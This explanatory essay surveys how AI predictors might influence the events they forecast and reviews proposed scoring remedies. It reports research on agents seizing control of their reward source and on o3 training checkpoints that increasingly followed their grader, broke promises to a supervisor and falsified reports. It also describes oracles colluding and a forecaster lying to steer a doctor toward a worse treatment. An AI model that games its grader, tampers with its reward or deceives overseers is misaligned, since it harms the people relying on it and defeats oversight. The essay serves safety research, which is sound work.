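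A stepwise baseline avoided both failures. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Once the agent had rescued the vase, doing nothing meant leaving it safe, so putting it back no longer reduced the penalty. To catch delayed effects, the method must also predict the later results of both acting and doing nothing. However, the stepwise baseline treats whatever the agent has already done as normal. If the greenhouse system had shut off the water during a repair, it would receive no further penalty for leaving the water off, and might be penalized for turning it back on.

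Both inaction baselines require an estimate of what would have happened, which brings back the problem of missing data. Suppose the greenhouse plants are equally likely to grow 8, 10 or 12 centimetres, and the designers estimate undisturbed growth with a simulation that makes its own random draw. If the system leaves the plants alone, real and simulated growth differ by 1.78 centimetres on average. If it holds every plant to exactly 10 centimetres, the average difference falls to 1.33. A penalty on this difference would again reward the system for removing natural variation. The designers could avoid this by comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes, or by exposing the simulated plants to the same random influences as the real ones. Either method would require an accurate model of an undisturbed greenhouse, and someone would have to keep the system from influencing that model too.

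### Taking over the source of reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of whatever supplies its reward, with catastrophic results. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can form two theories that fit all its data so far. One is that the reward is the number on the box, and the other is that it is the number the camera sees.

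The agent can find out which theory is right by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the reward depends on the box's number, the agent loses at most 0.6 on the step it spends testing. If the reward depends on the camera's reading, it gains 0.4 on every step, or 400 in all. An agent that wants reward should run the test even if it gives the camera theory a probability of only 0.2 per cent. The test will support that theory, because the reward does come from the camera. The agent then has a reason to protect the paper from anyone who might take it away, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to keep finding uses for more energy and resources in doing so.

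The argument rests on assumptions that Cohen and colleagues set out. Their agent forms theories about its environment at least as well as a person does, and it plans sensibly under uncertainty, taking into account what it could learn from an experiment. It has no strong built-in preference for the theory its designers intended, and it gives up little by running the experiment. They also assume that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could carry out the takeover, unless there is a theoretical argument that it couldn't, and that an advanced agent can usually beat weaker opponents at a winnable game.

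For a predictor, the two theories would be that its score depends on what happens and that its score depends on what the log records. The records of past forecasts fit both theories, as long as nobody has tampered with the log. But the argument is about agents that plan well ahead and are still learning what their reward depends on, and many predictors do neither. Once training has ended, a model may act on its existing habits and have no theory of its reward to test. Cohen and colleagues discuss possible ways to avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people and agents that plan only over short periods.

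### Predictors with no power to act

Greater accuracy doesn't always make a predictor more dangerous, because most predictors can't affect what they predict. A better weather model, for example, still can't calm a storm.

It gives less protection when people act on the forecasts, as the bank run showed. Forecasts can also lead to bad results when the predictor has no tendency to manipulate. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and others, in which a system predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the system would forecast the same image as if the diamond were safe. If the owners compare many security plans and choose the one with the best-looking forecast, they may pick one that makes the camera show a diamond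 without protecting the real one. The owners' search causes this result, even though the predictor reports truthfully what the camera will show.

Developers also have commercial reasons to let predictors act. People who want good forecasts want the system to look things up and run tests, and those who trade on forecasts want it to place orders.

### Short horizons and the cost of interference

Interference may also lose a system more points than it gains. Suppose that a system loses 50 points to bad forecasts during the upheaval of taking control of a target, then scores 0.6 points better on every later step. It recovers the loss only after 84 steps, so if it is optimizing over just the next 50, it does better to leave the target alone. The same is true if it counts each step as worth 2 per cent less than the one before, because all the later gains together are then worth only 30 points.

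A commenter on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, writing about reward in general, objects that training currently gives credit over short periods, so sneaky attempts to gain power are unlikely to be rewarded in time. The reply is that training meant to produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones too. The commenter accepts this but says it supports a conclusion more like "this might happen" than "this is doomed".

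That seems right. In the example, if a more skilful system could take control and lose only 10 points to the upheaval, it would come out ahead after 17 steps. Longer tasks also favour interference because they give the gains more time to build up. A short horizon therefore protects against interference that loses many points at first, but does little to prevent interference that loses few, such as altering a record.

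### Whether trained systems want a high score

The broadest objection is that a system trained on a score won't necessarily want a high score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it, but this doesn't guarantee that the system will come to value reward. Turner compares this with how many people avoid an addictive drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding and don't want to become someone who wants it. There are some theorems showing that learning ends in the policy with the highest reward, but they apply only if the learner keeps trying every option, including ones that a capable agent might choose never to try.

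On this view, a forecasting agent that has never loaded a coin has never been rewarded for it, and may have no tendency to start. Maier and colleagues also reject the idea that training delivers what the objective specifies, for three reasons. The model may be unable to represent the best possible behaviour, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding the best version available. This worries them because the resulting errors won't necessarily favour what the developers wanted. The same errors are also a reason to doubt that a real system will reach a degenerate optimum exactly.

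Turner's argument shows that a system need not come to pursue reward, but not how often one will. One reason to expect it is selection. Training makes a way of thinking more common if it tends to raise the score, and on almost any task, it raises the score to work out what is favored by the grader, which is whatever scores the model's answers, often a program. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of this process in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

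A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a model can raise its score on one kind of task with a trick that it uses 1 per cent of the time at first. It also starts out working out what the grader rewards 0.01 per cent of the time. Whenever either habit helps on a training step, its frequency relative to ordinary behaviour rises by a factor of 1.01. After 1,000 steps on that kind of task, the model uses the trick about 99 per cent of the time. If the 1,000 steps are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick helps on only 100 steps and stays near 1 per cent. Working out what the grader rewards helps on all 1,000 steps and rises to about 67 per cent.

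*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could help to test whether the toy model in *Physics of RL* describes real training. If it does, the training that makes general-purpose models broadly useful also favours reward-seeking, because its tasks are very varied.

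*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an AI that wants to raise the reward recorded in its log files. If its best option is to do the task well, it earns real reward and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the log without changing the reward used in training, the edit earns no reward and training doesn't strengthen the motive. A weak system could therefore acquire the motive by doing the task well, then edit the log instead once it became capable enough to reach it.

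### Evidence from recent models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow their graders by changing what the models believe their graders want. Behaviour alone is a poor guide, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly prefers more often than the other copy does, the model is following the grader. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law took the users' place.

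Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party's preferences conflicted with them. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

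A further experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Saved version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

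In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so the documents behind that figure had not made it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. A test on falsifying reports gave a similar result, with a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

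Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the leadership and one users. The method identified the right party for the first two, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model's incomplete training and to the starting model's existing lean towards the grader. The method may still overstate the grader's pull, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but a constant bias could not explain why the pull grew during training.

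Training models to cheat also made them favour the grader more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its tests. After this training, the model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, whose training had produced less cheating, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

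The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives a further reason why patches may fail. When developers penalise bad behaviour, a reward-seeking model may learn only that the behaviour is no longer rewarded in that setting. It would look the same as a well-behaved model as long as a grader was watching.

In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models played four games with loopholes, one of which let them tamper with their reward. They often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as playing down problems in their own work, although their misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

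The evidence is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model family, and the two training runs may have differed in many ways, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. OpenAI has also reported that adding a small amount of training on good conduct to a realistic reinforcement learning run improved a model's results on many separate tests, including tests of deception and of cheating for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that systems with such motives will arise, partly because some training techniques let well-meaning models score nearly as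 well.

All of this evidence concerns rewards for completing tasks, and only some of it carries over to prediction objectives. It applies most directly to a forecasting agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its prediction score. Such an agent could come to pursue the score its grader records. This would be hard to detect and mostly harmless on questions that are already settled, because an honest forecast is the best way to get a high score under a proper scoring rule. The goal would matter once the agent could affect the event or the record. The evidence has very little bearing on a model that has only learned to predict existing text, since that training never rewarded it for an action.

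Following a grader's taste in code is also a much smaller step than freezing a target. The o3 versions changed their own answers or broke a promise, but a forecaster would have to work out how an action would alter a later observation and then take that action, which none of these experiments tested. A developer could adapt the method by training one copy of a forecasting agent to believe that its questions are settled by the event itself, and another to believe that they are settled by a log the agent can change. If only the second copy interfered with the log in a sealed test environment, that would be direct evidence of a predictor acting to improve its score.

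## Remedies that remove the reward for influence

A developer who can't tell whether a forecaster is pursuing a high score can still change the scoring so that the forecaster gains nothing by influencing events. Side-effect penalties keep the reward for influence but counter it with a penalty. Several other proposals try to remove the reward altogether.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

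Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, begin with the pessimistic assumption that their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward by escaping its makers' control, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. If people read every answer, an oracle that maximises reward will give that one.

Their counterfactual oracle never earns a reward for an answer that people read. It works like this:

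1. The oracle answers a question, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an erasure, and it happens with some small probability.
2. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

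The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is the scoring rule. An answer that tricks its readers gains nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is already fixed at zero. When there are no readers, the answer can't affect F, so the usual guarantee of honesty applies again. The best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it.

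Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did see a forecast, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network forecast 6, and the only forecast that would come true once published was 10.5. Because the network learned only from erasures, it learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

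Whether that is a drawback depends on why people asked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that people can prove wrong by acting on them.

The method also needs a way to settle each question after an erasure. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try it even though nobody has seen the oracle's advice. Training is also slow, because if the system hides one answer in a hundred, it learns nothing from the other ninety-nine. The automatic scorer still receives the hidden answer, so the incentive to manipulate returns if an answer can corrupt the scorer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but the answers would be only as good as that model's representation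 of a world without them.

Using several oracles can undo the design. After an erasure, people still lack an answer and may ask another oracle the same question. The first oracle's best forecast then has to account for the replacement's answer. If the replacement is going to say 6, the company will earn 7.8, so the first oracle should say 7.8. Suppose people always ask another oracle after an erasure, and every oracle accounts for this. If they all give the same answer, it has to be 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast the design was meant to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. One laboratory could obey that rule, but it would be hard to enforce across many companies whose oracles all forecast the same economy.

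### Limiting what an oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. People read its answers and score them, so it can still gain by influencing events, but it can't send a long, persuasive message. Its reward must depend on one question at a time, because otherwise it could spread a harmful message over several harmless-looking answers.

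Suppose people ask the oracle which company's shares will do best over the next week. It gets 1 point if its choice comes top, 0 if it comes last and something in between otherwise. Announcing a company could itself push up its share price. The safest questions have the same best answer whether or not the oracle gives it. The worst are those where naming an unlikely event makes it likely. "Will there be a run on this bank?" is a bad question even for an oracle that can say only yes or no, because a yes may be enough to start the run.

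Some questions are hard to score because nobody sees what the alternative would have achieved. If an oracle is asked which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's reward is how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

Low-bandwidth oracles can also become unsafe in combination. If people think any message of up to 5 bits is safe, they can let an oracle choose among 32 answers. But if they combine 5-bit messages from two oracles into a 10-bit answer, there are 1,024 possible answers, and checking the 32 short messages doesn't show that all of them are safe. The oracles have no reason to cooperate if people can score one oracle's half before asking the other. But if only the complete answer can be scored, both rewards depend on it, and the oracles may together send a message that neither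 could send alone.

### Forecasting each possible response

Many forecasts change an outcome only because someone acts on them. A forecaster can account for this by making conditional forecasts, which give a separate prediction for each possible response. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under different levels of pollution. Conditional forecasts also solve the problem in the Covid-19 example, where every forecast came out wrong. The forecaster predicts many infections without social distancing and few with it. The government then orders distancing, and infections stay low, as predicted.

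Boeken and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. If F is the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome, the condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that the forecaster issues F. In words, once we know the response, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. If all the forecaster knows is which things influence which, the condition is also necessary. Whenever the forecast has some other route to the outcome, there is a possible world with the same pattern of influences in which no forecast is correct.

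In the Covid-19 case, the condition fails if an alarming forecast also makes people stay at home without an order. The forecaster could add "how many people stay at home" to the listed responses, but each added yes-or-no response doubles the number of combinations to forecast, and eight give 256. In a milder example from Hudson, a professor uses forecasts to choose a restaurant. If the professor is told that they won't enjoy lunch at one restaurant, they may order something cheap there and so make the forecast come true. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

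### Steering the decision

Even when the condition holds, a forecaster can raise its score by influencing which of its conditional forecasts gets tested, like the traffic forecaster that sent every driver to the more predictable road. Hudson repeats an example that the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. In a medical version, treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter, and the forecaster knows this. The doctor uses whichever treatment has the better forecast, and the forecaster gets the log score for its forecast of that treatment, where higher is better.

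If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

If the forecaster says that A cures only 20 per cent and is honest about B, the doctor chooses B and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

The lie halves the patient's chance of a cure. It also can't be detected from the forecaster's record, because the forecast for B was correct and nobody tried A. Boeken and colleagues show that the Brier loss rewards the same lie, because lying reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0.19.

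Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can remove the reward for influence if there is one forecaster and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so designers can use it without saying which outcomes are good.

The doctor could avoid this result by sometimes choosing at random. Chen and colleagues proposed a method in 2011 in which the decision maker takes every action with some probability and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the doctor gives the worse-looking treatment to one patient in a hundred, the forecaster's score for that patient is multiplied by a hundred. On average, both forecasts then count equally, however often the doctor uses each treatment. An honest forecaster's expected score is −1.255, the sum of the scores for A and B, while forecasting 20 per cent for A lowers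 it to −1.479. But the method requires giving some patients the treatment that looks worse. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions even occasionally, and that training with tiny probabilities requires enormous amounts of data.

Another remedy is to reward the forecaster when the patient recovers, so that it gains by leading the doctor to A. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. If designers know the best treatment is better than any other by at least some margin, they can keep the bonus below that margin so that the forecaster never gains by steering the doctor to a worse treatment. However, designers now have to say which outcomes are good, which they may have used a predictor to avoid. The forecaster is also rewarded for the patient's recovery, or for the record of it, which brings back the reward for influence, now directed at an outcome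 the designers chose.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric score but uses at least two forecasters. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other forecasters

Here, s is an ordinary proper score, pᵢ is forecaster i's prediction for the chosen action, and q is the true distribution of outcomes. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero.

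An expected log score is −H(q) − D(q‖p), where H is the entropy of the outcome and D is the forecaster's error. If there are two forecasters, X and Y, subtracting Y's score from X's leaves

D(q‖p_Y) − D(q‖p_X)

The entropy cancels, so if X steers the doctor to a treatment with more predictable results, both scores rise by the same amount and X gains nothing. Like context swapping, the method gives the benefit of an easier target to another learner, so it can't reward the learner that made the target easier.

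Suppose the doctor believes the more hopeful forecast for each treatment and picks the treatment that looks best. Both forecasters are honest about B. The table shows X's expected score and the doctor's choice.

| | Y says 50% for A | Y says 20% for A |
|---|---|---|
| X says 50% for A | 0, doctor chooses A | +0.223, doctor chooses A |
| X says 20% for A | −0.223, doctor chooses A | 0, doctor chooses B |

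If both understate A, the doctor chooses B, but either forecaster could then gain 0.223 by telling the truth. Hudson proves more generally that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities and none can gain by changing its own report, the decision maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. Believing the hopeful forecast helps because one honest forecaster can then get an action chosen even if the others have undervalued it. Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, but it may fail with three or more because one forecaster can't always outweigh the rest.

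Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident. The method can handle many actions by repeatedly comparing one half of them with the other, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 actions. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes still go unscored, so they may be wrong. The decision maker can correct this by choosing at random among the acceptable actions, and never has to take a catastrophic one.

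Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Training gave the models direct credit for their influence on the decision, which made steering as easy as possible to learn. Under an ordinary score, the models became very accurate about the action the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results also stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving.

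The competing forecasts came from a single model. In one version, the model competed with a frozen copy of itself. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts. This second version also worked on models that had already learned to steer outcomes, and it removed this behavior faster and more completely than ending the reward for influence did. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule and the number of forecasters, but no one has shown the same effect with real data.

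Collusion is a risk because it doesn't lower the forecasters' scores. X and Y can't both gain from a pact, since their scores add up to zero, but if both understate A, each scores zero, as they would if both were honest. If both had some other reason to prefer B, their only incentive to break the pact would be the 0.223 that either could gain by reporting honestly while the other didn't. Two copies of the same model might never break it, because they would tend to make the same choice.

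Using very different forecasters would make a pact less likely, but they would also differ more in what they know, and a forecaster can gain by steering the decision towards whatever its rival predicts worst. Suppose treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and B cures 5 per cent. X knows this, but Y believes that A cures 50 per cent and B cures 55 per cent. If X is honest, the doctor chooses A and X's expected score is 0.02. If X instead says 50 per cent for A, the doctor believes Y's forecast for B and chooses B. X's expected score then rises to 0.59, because it correctly said 5 per cent for B.

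Hudson leaves the theory of unequal knowledge to future work, but considers it less of a concern when both forecasts come from one model. The experiments partly support this, since two different forecasts from one model did not lead to dishonesty. But forecasts from one model are also the most likely to go wrong together.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues remove the entropy from the score without using a second forecaster. They estimate the divergence, which is the forecaster's own error, and score only that. In the earlier example, a forecast of 80 per cent had a better Brier loss than the accurate forecast of 70 per cent. The divergence is 0.0056 for the 80 per cent forecast and zero for the accurate one, so the accurate forecast now scores better.

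A single outcome doesn't reveal its own probability, so the method needs several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If the forecast is f, and the event happens in a share p̂ of n cases, the Brier version of the estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance, because even a perfect forecast will differ from the share observed in a small sample. Suppose the forecast is 80 per cent and the event happens in 7 cases out of 10. The estimate is 0.010 − 0.023 = −0.013, which is below the perfect score of zero. Such errors cancel out on average, so the expected score is correct for any sample of at least two cases.

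A hospital could use this method if it gave the same risk forecast to hundreds of similar patients, but a newspaper could not use it for a single bank or election. Forecasts that would each come true all have a divergence of zero, so the score can't favour the forecast that saves the bank. The forecaster also no longer gains by understating how well treatment A works, but the method doesn't penalise doing so if nobody then tries A.

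The proofs assume that the forecaster knows how outcomes respond to its forecasts. A forecaster that knows less keeps some incentive to influence outcomes. Suppose it can't tell whether a coin lands heads 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the time. Its best forecast is 50 per cent, which has a divergence of 0.04 either way. Swapping in a two-headed coin would reduce the divergence to zero, but it would reduce the ordinary Brier loss by 0.25. The correction therefore removes most of the reward for loading the coin, and the remainder depends on how much the forecaster has left to learn.

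### Training that ignores consequences

All of these methods score a forecaster on events that happen after its forecast. The Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, keeps such events out of training. According to LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, agency depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and the aim is to build a highly intelligent system while limiting its goals and its ability to act.

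Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data to estimate how likely statements are to be true. They call its training consequence-invariant because the effects of its answers can't influence how training changes it or which version the developers keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. People can also record the effects and add them to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

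The predictor treats publishing a forecast as an action with consequences. A newspaper could ask it how likely a bank run would be if the paper published a forecast of 10 per cent, and then ask the same about other forecasts. Separate code, called a scaffold, looks for forecasts that would still be accurate once published. Here it would find 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and could choose 10 because that makes a bank run least likely. People can inspect and change the code that sets the rule for choosing.

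Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider relabellings of future events that do not change the system's initial assumptions, such as swapping left and right in a symmetrical world. A predictor is consequence-invariant if such a relabelling leaves its answers unchanged, and they set a similar condition for training.

In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast as long as that is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor could keep the number near 10 by forecasting a 75 per cent chance of moving up when it is below 10 and a 25 per cent chance when it is above. The symmetry condition rules this out, because the predictor would treat 10 differently from −10. But, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the condition allows a predictor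 to keep the number near zero, since zero is its own mirror image. The training still wouldn't reward the predictor for doing so.

### Separating facts from reported speech

A model trained to continue human writing learns to reproduce what people would say, including their mistakes, lies and goals. Bengio and colleagues want to convert the training data into two kinds of records, those of facts, such as measurements, computed results and proofs, and those showing only that someone said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is.

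The predictor then has to explain why the society said so, and it must always consider whether the claim is true. It therefore practices judging whether claims are true, even in fields where most of the data are opinions. A user can ask whether something is true and get a probability instead of an imitation of what people would write. The paper sets out what the conversion has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

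According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The paper is more cautious and accepts that the network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, or contain a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

### The safety bound and its assumptions

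Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, despite this check, its answers together would raise the risk above an agreed limit. They consider harms that a predictor could cause only through many coordinated underestimates of the risk or a very large one.

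Their main theorem says that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines once C and R are defined, so the safety argument depends on whether both are small.

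Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be tiny with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. A predictor that wrongly considered flattery harmless might approve every reply, and if 1 per cent of predictors shared that mistake, R could be as high as 1 per cent. They acknowledge more generally that their argument for a small R can fail if harmful errors coincide with common ways for a predictor to be wrong.

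The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for its effects and so could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is the assumption that consequence-invariant training supports most directly. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training losses, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

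The argument also assumes that an ideal predictor would be safe over the whole time people use it. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, too little to trigger the check. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 148 and raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues note that their bound doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor. It measures safety by the best estimate that the data support, so it doesn't protect against dangers that the data don't reveal. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the initial assumptions, and it doesn't cover hostile questions, agents built around the predictor or groups of interacting predictors. Their arguments for accuracy apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing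 power.

### Putting the predictor inside an agent

Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the world is demanding agents with goals, and that in the short term a predictor could help monitor them. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not.

Building the predictor into an agent can bring back the incentive to make the world predictable, depending on what developers reward. An agent that uses the unchanged predictor to try to shorten hospital waiting times may do harm in other ways, but it gains nothing from accurate forecasts as such. If developers instead train the whole agent on the accuracy of its live forecasts, it can again be rewarded for changing events.

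A company could also bring the incentive back without retraining the predictor, by releasing several scaffolds and keeping the one whose forecasts proved most accurate. Bengio and colleagues require scaffolds to make their choices by explicit, audited criteria, and their examples use fixed data or predicted harm. To avoid this problem, the company would have to choose between scaffolds by the same kind of criteria.

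An agent can also search for the mistakes of a good predictor. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in every 1,000. If an agent proposes 5,000 such plans, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 99 per cent. The safety bound doesn't limit this search, because it covers only how often training produces a dangerous predictor.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* responds to an earlier version of the proposal. It argues that the system would run into the same alignment failures as an agent, and that the proposal lacks a careful account of what would follow if it succeeded. It also questions whether an AI system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 version largely avoids this last objection because its predictor models the effects of its own published answers.

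The objection about agents is harder to answer. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest, and a predictor that rates plans can become an agent in the same way. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goals would then be in the scaffold, where people can inspect them. This would make the system's goals easier to see, but it wouldn't stop people from giving it harmful ones.
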